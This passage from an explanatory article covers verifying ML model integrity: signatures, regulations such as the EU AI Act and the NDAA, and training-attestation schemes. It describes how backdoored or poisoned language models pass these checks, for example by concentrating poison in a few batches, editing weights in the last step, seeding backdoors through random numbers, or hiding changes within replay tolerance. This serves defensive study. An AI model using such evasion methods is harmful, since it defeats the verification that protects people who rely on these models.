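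The check works only if the script specifies the expected signer. A program that checks only whether a signature is valid would accept Mithril's signature, and so would a user who copied the signer's name from the fake page. A missing signature is a warning only to someone who knows that the real publisher signs its models. Kaggle's prototype has the same limit. It would also sign a model from a lookalike account, so the user would still have to notice the missing letter in the account's name.

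The signature exposes the false name here. Mithril later offered the same model under its own name, and its signature on that copy would have been genuine.

### A file swapped by the host

Now suppose the user has the right page, but the host, or an intruder with write access to its storage, has replaced the weights. The hash of the download won't match IBM's hash. The user can detect this only if they got IBM's hash from another source, because anyone who can replace the file can probably also replace a hash posted beside it.

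A signature avoids this problem, since the host can't sign as IBM. The protection is weaker when the host also confirms signers' identities, as in Kaggle's prototype, because a dishonest host could pose as any of its account holders and sign the replacement. The real publisher could discover the fraud only by checking the transparency log, which would contain the extra signature. Users who rely on the host's "signed" label are trusting the host in any case.

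A host can also supply an old version that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature, so a user who needs a particular version should also check the file against that version's hash. A check at download can't detect later changes on the user's own server, so there is reason to repeat it whenever the model loads.

Many people run a GGUF file converted by a third party instead of the signed original, so the original's hash and signature don't apply to the file they run. The third party can sign its own file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest third party can sign a backdoored file just as validly. To verify the conversion, someone has to repeat it and get exactly the same file.

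Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. In 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data were available. None recorded the full software environment that produced the file, and the format has no field for it. The environment can change the numerical results because some compilers merge a multiplication and the following addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, $1.11 \times 1.11 - 1.23$ is 0 if the computer first rounds 1.2321 to 1.23, and 0.0021 if it doesn't.

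The published information for four repositories of Qwen models wasn't enough to reproduce any of their files in a popular 4-bit format. Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, the compiler setting used in rounding to 4 bits and, for some models, the compression method for each matrix. They could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Both files from a Granite repository also matched. The conversions were therefore mostly honest and repeatable, but users had no practical way to know. If everyone used one particular compiler setting, the files would match on all the platforms tested, and perplexity, a measure of the model's prediction error, would rise by only 0.06%.

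Liu and Tsai recommend accepting only exact matches, because ordinary rounding differences could hide scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and the statistical tests missed one targeted edit. Even an exact match doesn't help if the publisher designed the source weights to turn harmful when compressed.

### A backdoor under a valid signature

Suppose an engineer slips 250 poisoned documents into a company's training data, and the company releases the model without knowing. The hash matches because nobody changed the file after its release. The signature is valid because the company signed it. The build record correctly identifies the program and the dataset, including the poisoned documents, and the bill of materials lists that dataset. All of these checks pass even though the backdoor works, and they would also pass if the chief executive had ordered it.

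OpenSSF acknowledges the gap: nothing indicates that a model on a hub matches what its developer intended during training.

| Record | What a successful check proves | Whose honesty it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is identical to the one with the published hash | Whoever supplied the hash, and everyone who shaped the original file |
| Signature | Someone with the signer's key or account signed exactly these files | The signer, anyone else who can use the account, and any service that confirms identities |
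| Build record | A particular person or build system declared that these inputs produced this file | Whoever runs the build system, and the authors of the code and data |
| AI bill of materials | If signed, that the publisher declared these components | The publisher, for both accuracy and completeness |
| Repeated conversion | This compressed file follows from these source weights and settings | The makers of the source weights and the calibration data |

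A build record can be completely accurate and still fail to reveal tampering. If it covers the code and data but not the source of the random numbers, a trainer could plant the 2022 random-feature backdoor without falsifying the record.

The records are more useful against an insider once someone becomes suspicious. If an engineer can't alter a level 3 record, they can't later deny which data and code went into the run, so investigators know where to search. Comparing hashes would reveal replaced files even if someone had reset their dates, as Tian Keyu's scripts allegedly did, because hashes depend only on a file's contents. A dishonest developer is harder to catch, because it may run the build system and write the record itself. Outsiders then need evidence about the training computation that doesn't depend on the developer's word.

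### What official rules ask for

Rules on model integrity can require evidence of origin (who made the model and from what), process (what precautions the organization took), or behavior (what the model does in tests).

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to model poisoning, which the Act defines as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. These requirements mainly concern process. Article 15 also requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy. That is evidence of behavior, but a backdoored model can be as accurate as a clean one. The article doesn't mention signatures or any other record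 of origin.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder or a poisoner of web pages much better than a provider that plants a backdoor in its own system. A bank that buys a loan classifier might have a stronger case against a supplier that poisoned a component. The EU AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use, but Article 15 will not apply to such uses until December 2, 2027, under a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it applies from August 2, 2028.

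The guidance on AI supply chains that the US National Security Agency lists under March 13, 2026 is mostly an Australian document. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026, with seven foreign agencies as co-signers. The NSA is the only American one. The guidance isn't binding, but it asks for all three sorts of evidence:

- for origin, bills of materials, hashes and signatures;
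- for process, assessments of suppliers, security terms in contracts and a register of approved model versions;
- for behavior, tests before use and throughout a model's life.

It also warns that hashes and signatures on data don't reveal changes made before publication, and refers readers to the same passage for models. The signed backdoor is such a change. Its advice on testing similarly cautions that a comparison is invalid if someone has compromised the reference data. Its suggestion that pruning or fine-tuning a model can reduce some poisoning is less reliable, because the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived several kinds of further training.

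The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and its definition of AI technology includes weights, training data and the software that tests whether a model is trustworthy. The secretary must also require contractors to follow the resulting practices, and had 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to send Congress a status update.

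Section 1513 calls for processes but doesn't specify signatures, bills of materials or tests for backdoors, although the framework could add them. It names insider threats only in the department's own workforce, so whether a contractor must guard against its own engineers depends on how the department writes the framework. The neighboring Section 1512 calls for standards on testing, auditing and monitoring the integrity of AI systems, according to a summary by Apollo Research (2025).

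## Proving how a model was trained

A training attestation is evidence that a training run followed its declared procedure, and outsiders can check it without trusting the developer's own records.

The most direct way to check how a model was trained is to repeat the whole run with the declared code and data, but this is expensive and often doesn't give exactly the same weights. Researchers have tried four cheaper approaches. A verifier can replay a sample of the training steps, ask for a cryptographic proof of the computation, use secure hardware to confirm which program ran, or test whether the model behaves as if it had been trained on the declared data.

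### Replaying a sample of the steps

In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples went into each batch. A verifier loads one saved state, repeats the training up to the next one, and compares the result with the trainer's. If the trainer invented the saved states or trained on other examples in between, the two results should differ.

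When a verifier replays part of a training run, the results differ slightly from the original even if everyone is honest, because processors round differently. The verifier therefore has to accept any result that is close enough, and an attacker can hide changes within that tolerance. These differences grow as the replay continues, so longer intervals need a larger tolerance.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack meant to change a model's answers to 100 chosen inputs on which its top two answers were nearly tied. At each training step, the attacker added a push toward the wrong answers, as large as the verifier's check allowed. When the check compared weights by their overall distance, the attack on the language model Qwen3-4B never worked if the verifier replayed one step at a time, but it worked 13% of the time with intervals of 100 steps and every time with intervals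 of 2,000. On the image classifier ResNet-152, it worked 60% of the time even with single steps.

Saving a model's weights at shorter intervals during training is safer but needs far more storage. Su and colleagues consider a run of a million steps that trains 24.9 million weights, which take up about 100 megabytes. Saving them after every step would take about 100 terabytes, while saving them every 2,000 steps would take about 50 gigabytes.

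Their own system, OVIG, keeps the long intervals but compares gradients instead of weights. The customer first publishes the starting model, the dataset, the training program and the random seeds (numbers from which a computer generates all its random numbers). The trainer saves the state every 2,000 steps during training, then posts a hash on a blockchain that commits it to those saved states. A public random number selects the intervals to check, in this case 5% of them, only after the hash is posted.

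A committee of five replays the selected intervals. At the end of each interval, the members compute the gradient for the same batch twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the trainer's. They compare the differences between the two gradients with limits measured beforehand in honest runs on ten kinds of graphics processor. The limits cover the whole range of differences because a single total could hide a big change in a few places.

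With this check, the attack failed at every interval length. OVIG also caught simpler cheating, such as skipping a tenth of each batch. In the main tests, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. The checks increased computation by an estimated 14.3%.

These results cover only the intervals that the committee replays. If it replays 5% of them, a trainer who tampers with one interval has a 95% chance of escaping, and 2,000 steps could be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Su and colleagues rely on money to deter this. The trainer pays a deposit and loses it if the committee finds cheating. Leaving out some smaller terms, the deposit has to exceed

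$$\frac{(1-p)V}{p-\eta},$$

where $p$ is the chance of catching the cheat, $\eta$ is the chance of rejecting an honest trainer, and $V$ is what the trainer would gain from the tampering. In their example the deposit is about $493, which may be enough to stop a trainer from cutting corners to save on computing. But if a backdoor is worth $1 million to the trainer, with $p = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.005$, the deposit has to be about $21 million. An intelligence service might not care about losing its deposit at all.

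The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that settle disputes between two parties who have both done the same computation. A referee asks each party for a hash of its state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Twenty rounds narrow a million steps down to one, and the referee repeats only that step. Honest machines must produce exactly the same numbers. A system called Verde achieves this by fixing the order of the calculations. The method also requires at least one honest party and paying for the training twice.

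### Checking the declared data statistically

A model usually does a little better on examples it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud based a test on this effect in 2023. The verifier runs the saved checkpoints on samples of the data the trainer declared, and checks that each checkpoint does unusually well on the batches that supposedly came just before it. The test takes little compute and can expose a trainer who declares data that the run never used.

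The test is much worse at detecting extra data. A model trained on every declared document and also on 250 poisoned ones will still show the expected pattern on the declared documents. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the test couldn't reliably detect such additions. When Su and colleagues tried a version of the test against their attack on Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded 86% of the time, the same rate as with no check.

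### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the private numbers that went into it. A trainer could use one to show that a model was trained on a particular dataset while keeping the dataset secret.

Some "proofs of training" establish much less than the name suggests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that some proofs cover every training update, while others certify only a property of the result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model with certain weights gets a claimed score on a set of test texts. The computation such a proof requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps, because the proof doesn't cover them. It doesn't protect against backdoors, since a backdoored model can get a normal score on ordinary text.

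Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove every update, but only for LoRA adapters. Their method has five stages:

1. The trainer publishes hashes of the starting model, the dataset and the training plan.
2. For each batch, the trainer proves that the examples belong to that dataset.
3. The trainer proves that the update followed the plan. Each proof includes hashes of the model before and after the step, which link it to its neighbors.
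4. The trainer combines the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. The verifier checks the combined proof against the published hashes.

The verifier can check the final proof, a file of about 4 megabytes, in less than 0.2 seconds, but producing it takes much longer. With texts of up to 2,048 tokens, proving each training step takes 16.8 seconds for an adapter of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. At the rank 8 speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. The proof system works with whole numbers, so the training has to use rounded values and approximations, which raised the model's prediction error (perplexity) by 2% to 3%.

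These times may not hold for a large base model. Akgül and colleagues' formula for the computation required includes the adapter's weights and the attention mechanism, but omits the multiplications by the frozen base weights, which also affect the gradients.

Proving how a whole network was trained is harder. Liu and Sharma cite a system called zkDL, which takes just under a second to prove each update of a network with 10 million weights. At the same proving time per weight, one update of a 32-billion-weight model would take almost an hour, and pretraining takes many thousands of updates. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still judged that methods for verifying training fall far short of what state-of-the-art models would require.

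### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. The processor hashes the program it loads there and signs the hash with a key built into the chip, so a customer can check which program ran. This adds little overhead because the program runs almost as usual.

Akgül and colleagues tried adding a protected area to their proofs and found that it made training 3% to 6% slower. Only the software that selects the examples and prepares the proofs ran in the protected area, and the gradients stayed outside, so the figure doesn't measure how much protecting all of the training would slow it down.

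Secure hardware requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer, and to trust that the trainer can't break into a machine in its own building. Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that AI programs on such hardware can still be vulnerable to attacks through the host computer or the processor's internal workings. Allen and colleagues consider secure hardware suitable only where there is already some reason to trust its operator.

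### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma published their system, Training Witnesses, in September 2026. It replays a random sample of steps, as proof-of-learning does, but keeps a record of every step and doesn't have to store the full weights each time. A small attestation program runs beside the training program on the trainer's own machines. For each step, it does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, of the optimizer's stored values and of the batch.
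2. The trainer carries out the step, and the attestation program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer values.
3. It calculates a random number from these records and a secret that the trainer doesn't know. In 1% of cases, this number tells it to repeat the step with the declared program and compare the results.
4. It adds a hash of the previous record, signs the new record, and replaces the signing key.

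The trainer has to commit to a result before learning whether the program will check it. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an old record without breaking the chain. The fingerprints at the start of each step must match those at the end of the previous one, so the trainer can't swap the weights between steps. Finally, the verifier calculates the finished model's fingerprint and looks for it in the records.

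The fingerprint of the weights, which the paper calls a sketch, has to be quick to calculate because the program calculates it at every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a much narrower matrix $Q$, whose columns are random unit vectors at right angles to each other, and hashes the result.

Suppose one row of weights is $(3, 0, 6)$ and $Q$ has the single column $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. The sketch of this row is $2 + 0 + 2 = 4$. Changing only one weight changes the sketch, so an attacker who wants to keep it at 4 has to change at least two, for example by changing the row to $(4, -1, 6)$. In general, if $Q$ has $l$ columns, a change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least $l+1$ weights in every row it touches.

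This gives a weaker guarantee than it may seem to. When the program repeats a step, it compares the sketches and the optimizer's values, but it compares only one randomly chosen weight directly. For a change to the weights that the sketch misses, the proof guarantees a chance of detection of only

$$p\,\frac{G}{N},$$

where $p$ is the chance of a check, $N$ is the number of weights and $G$ is the smallest number that such a change can alter. If $l$ is 41 and the change affects a single row of a model with 2 billion weights, this is about one in five billion.

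The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma took a finished model with 100 million weights and tried to change its output on chosen texts without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every attempt, including those that changed the weights only in directions it shouldn't have been able to detect.

The attestation program also records hashes of short passages of the training data. A verifier who has a particular passage can check whether the run used it without seeing the rest of the data. The attestation program limits the size of the declared training code, since a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it.

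Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, checking 1% of the steps made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this on two graphics processors over 100 million tokens, a very small part of a normal pretraining run.

| Approach | Model in the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
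| Recording every step and replaying 1% (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion weights, all trained | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Replaying 5% of intervals (Su and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, with 24.9 million weights trained | 14.3% more computation |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (zkDL) | 10 million weights | Just under a second for each update |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | LoRA adapters of rank 8 and 16 | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each step |
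| Secure hardware, for part of the software (Akgül and colleagues) | LoRA adapters | 3% to 6% more time |
| Statistical check of the data (Su and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Running saved checkpoints on samples of data |

Training Witnesses relies on the strong assumption that the trainer cannot forge what the attestation program does, even though the program runs on the trainer's computer and its secrets are stored there. The developers scrambled the code to make these secrets hard to extract. Anyone who extracted the signing key could presumably write a false record of an entire run.

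Liu and Sharma had an AI agent based on the language model Kimi K3 attack the attestation program for eight hours, and the agent failed to break it. They don't claim that the program is completely secure, and one failed attempt is little evidence of what a state could do in months. The design also allows for a version that proves cryptographically that the program ran correctly. This version wouldn't need scrambled code, but it would be slower.

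### How many bad steps does a backdoor need?

If a verifier checks each step with probability $p$ and a check always exposes a bad step, the chance of catching a trainer who takes $k$ bad steps is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$, the verifier's chance of catching at least one bad step is 1% if there is one, 63% if there are 100, and 95% if there are 300.

A trainer who secretly adds 250 poisoned documents, each in a different step, has about a 92% chance of getting caught. If the trainer puts 50 of them in each batch, only five steps are poisoned, and the chance drops to about 5%. Liu and Sharma report that their system detects harmful amounts of undeclared data almost every time, but in their tests the data was spread uniformly over the run. Concentrating the poison in fewer steps may weaken the backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that poison worked best in fine-tuning when they spread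 it evenly.

An attacker who edits the weights directly doesn't face this trade-off. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 needed changes to only 6,092 weights. A trainer could make such an edit in the last step of the run and record the result as that step's output. The chain of records would be unbroken, and a verifier who replayed 1% of the steps would miss the edit 99% of the time. The verifier could always replay the last few steps, but the trainer could then make the edit earlier and hope that it survived the remaining training. To have a 95% chance of catching one bad step at an unknown point, the verifier has to replay 95% of the run, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of every update leaves no step unchecked.

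A run with 300 bad steps passes about one time in 20, so a trainer with enough computing power could repeat the run until it passed. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma have the verifier register each attempt in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure.

### Who chooses the random numbers?

The random-feature backdoor from 2022 would pass even if the verifier could check every training step perfectly, because the backdoor comes from the random numbers used in training, and a replay starts from the same numbers.

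Training Witnesses has this weakness. The verifier gets the initial weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can hide little in them that an inspection would miss. The white-box proofs show that this assumption can fail for some kinds of network, though they don't cover ordinary language models. If the run starts from someone else's base model, the initial weights can contain any backdoor already in that model.

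Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies.

The verifier can supply the random numbers as part of the input. OVIG does something similar: the customer publishes the seeds before training starts, so the trainer can't choose them. This works well when the customer is the only user. If other people will also use the model, they have to trust the customer, who could have tampered with the numbers too.

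The trainer can instead choose the numbers and prove that it sampled them correctly. Tampered numbers look random, so the proof has to show where the numbers came from. For example, the trainer could commit to its program, wait for an unpredictable public random value, and prove that it used a standard generator to calculate the initial weights from that value.

Several servers can also generate the numbers together. Suppose three servers need a random digit. Each picks a digit in secret and publishes a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope. Then they all reveal their digits, add them up and keep the last digit of the total. If they picked 4, 9 and 7, the total is 20 and the result is 0. As long as one server picked its digit at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other two did. The commitments prevent a dishonest server from waiting to see the other digits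 before choosing its own. (A server that dislikes the result can still refuse to open its envelope, so the protocol needs a rule for that.)

Each remedy only provides honest random numbers, so the verifier still has to check that the training used them. If a verifier had honest random numbers and a proof of every step, a trainer could no longer secretly edit the weights or tamper with the initial ones. The trainer would have to put the backdoor in the declared data or program. That would be progress, because no one has proved that an attacker who controls only the data can plant an undetectable backdoor.

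### Faithful training on a bad plan

An attestation shows that the trainer followed the plan, but the plan can be harmful. If the declared dataset contains the few hundred poisoned documents that a simple backdoor needs, the trainer can process them honestly and every check will pass. Akgül and colleagues can also prove that a run stayed within a quota, such as a limit on the share of medical examples, but a poisoned example can count toward a quota like any other. The passage search in Training Witnesses helps only after someone has found the poisoned text and wants to know which models trained on it.

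The declared program can itself be harmful. If it includes Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code, a replay will create the same poisoned examples and produce the same weights. In Training Witnesses, the verifier doesn't need to see the program, because the records only have to show that the trainer used the same one throughout.

The attestation program in Training Witnesses repeats steps on the trainer's machines, using the same compiled code as the original run. If somebody had tampered with the compiler, the replay would probably repeat the effect. OVIG's committee uses its own machines, so it has a better chance of noticing the tampering, provided its members didn't install the same compromised software.

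This matters most when the customer hires the trainer for its expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their remedies work only when the trainer supplies nothing but computing power, and they leave the harder case to future research. OVIG makes the same assumption, because its customer specifies the model, the data and every setting in advance. A bank with no machine-learning staff can't do that. The company it hires would choose the data, write the program and then produce a valid proof that it had followed its own instructions. A developer that trains and sells its own models also writes its own instructions, and its customers have even less say in them.

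The proof would still help the bank, because it would tie the finished weights to a specific program and dataset, which the bank could give to a second expert to examine. A training program is much easier to read than billions of weights, although a few hundred bad documents could still go unnoticed in a large dataset. But if the company keeps the program and data secret, the expert can't examine them.
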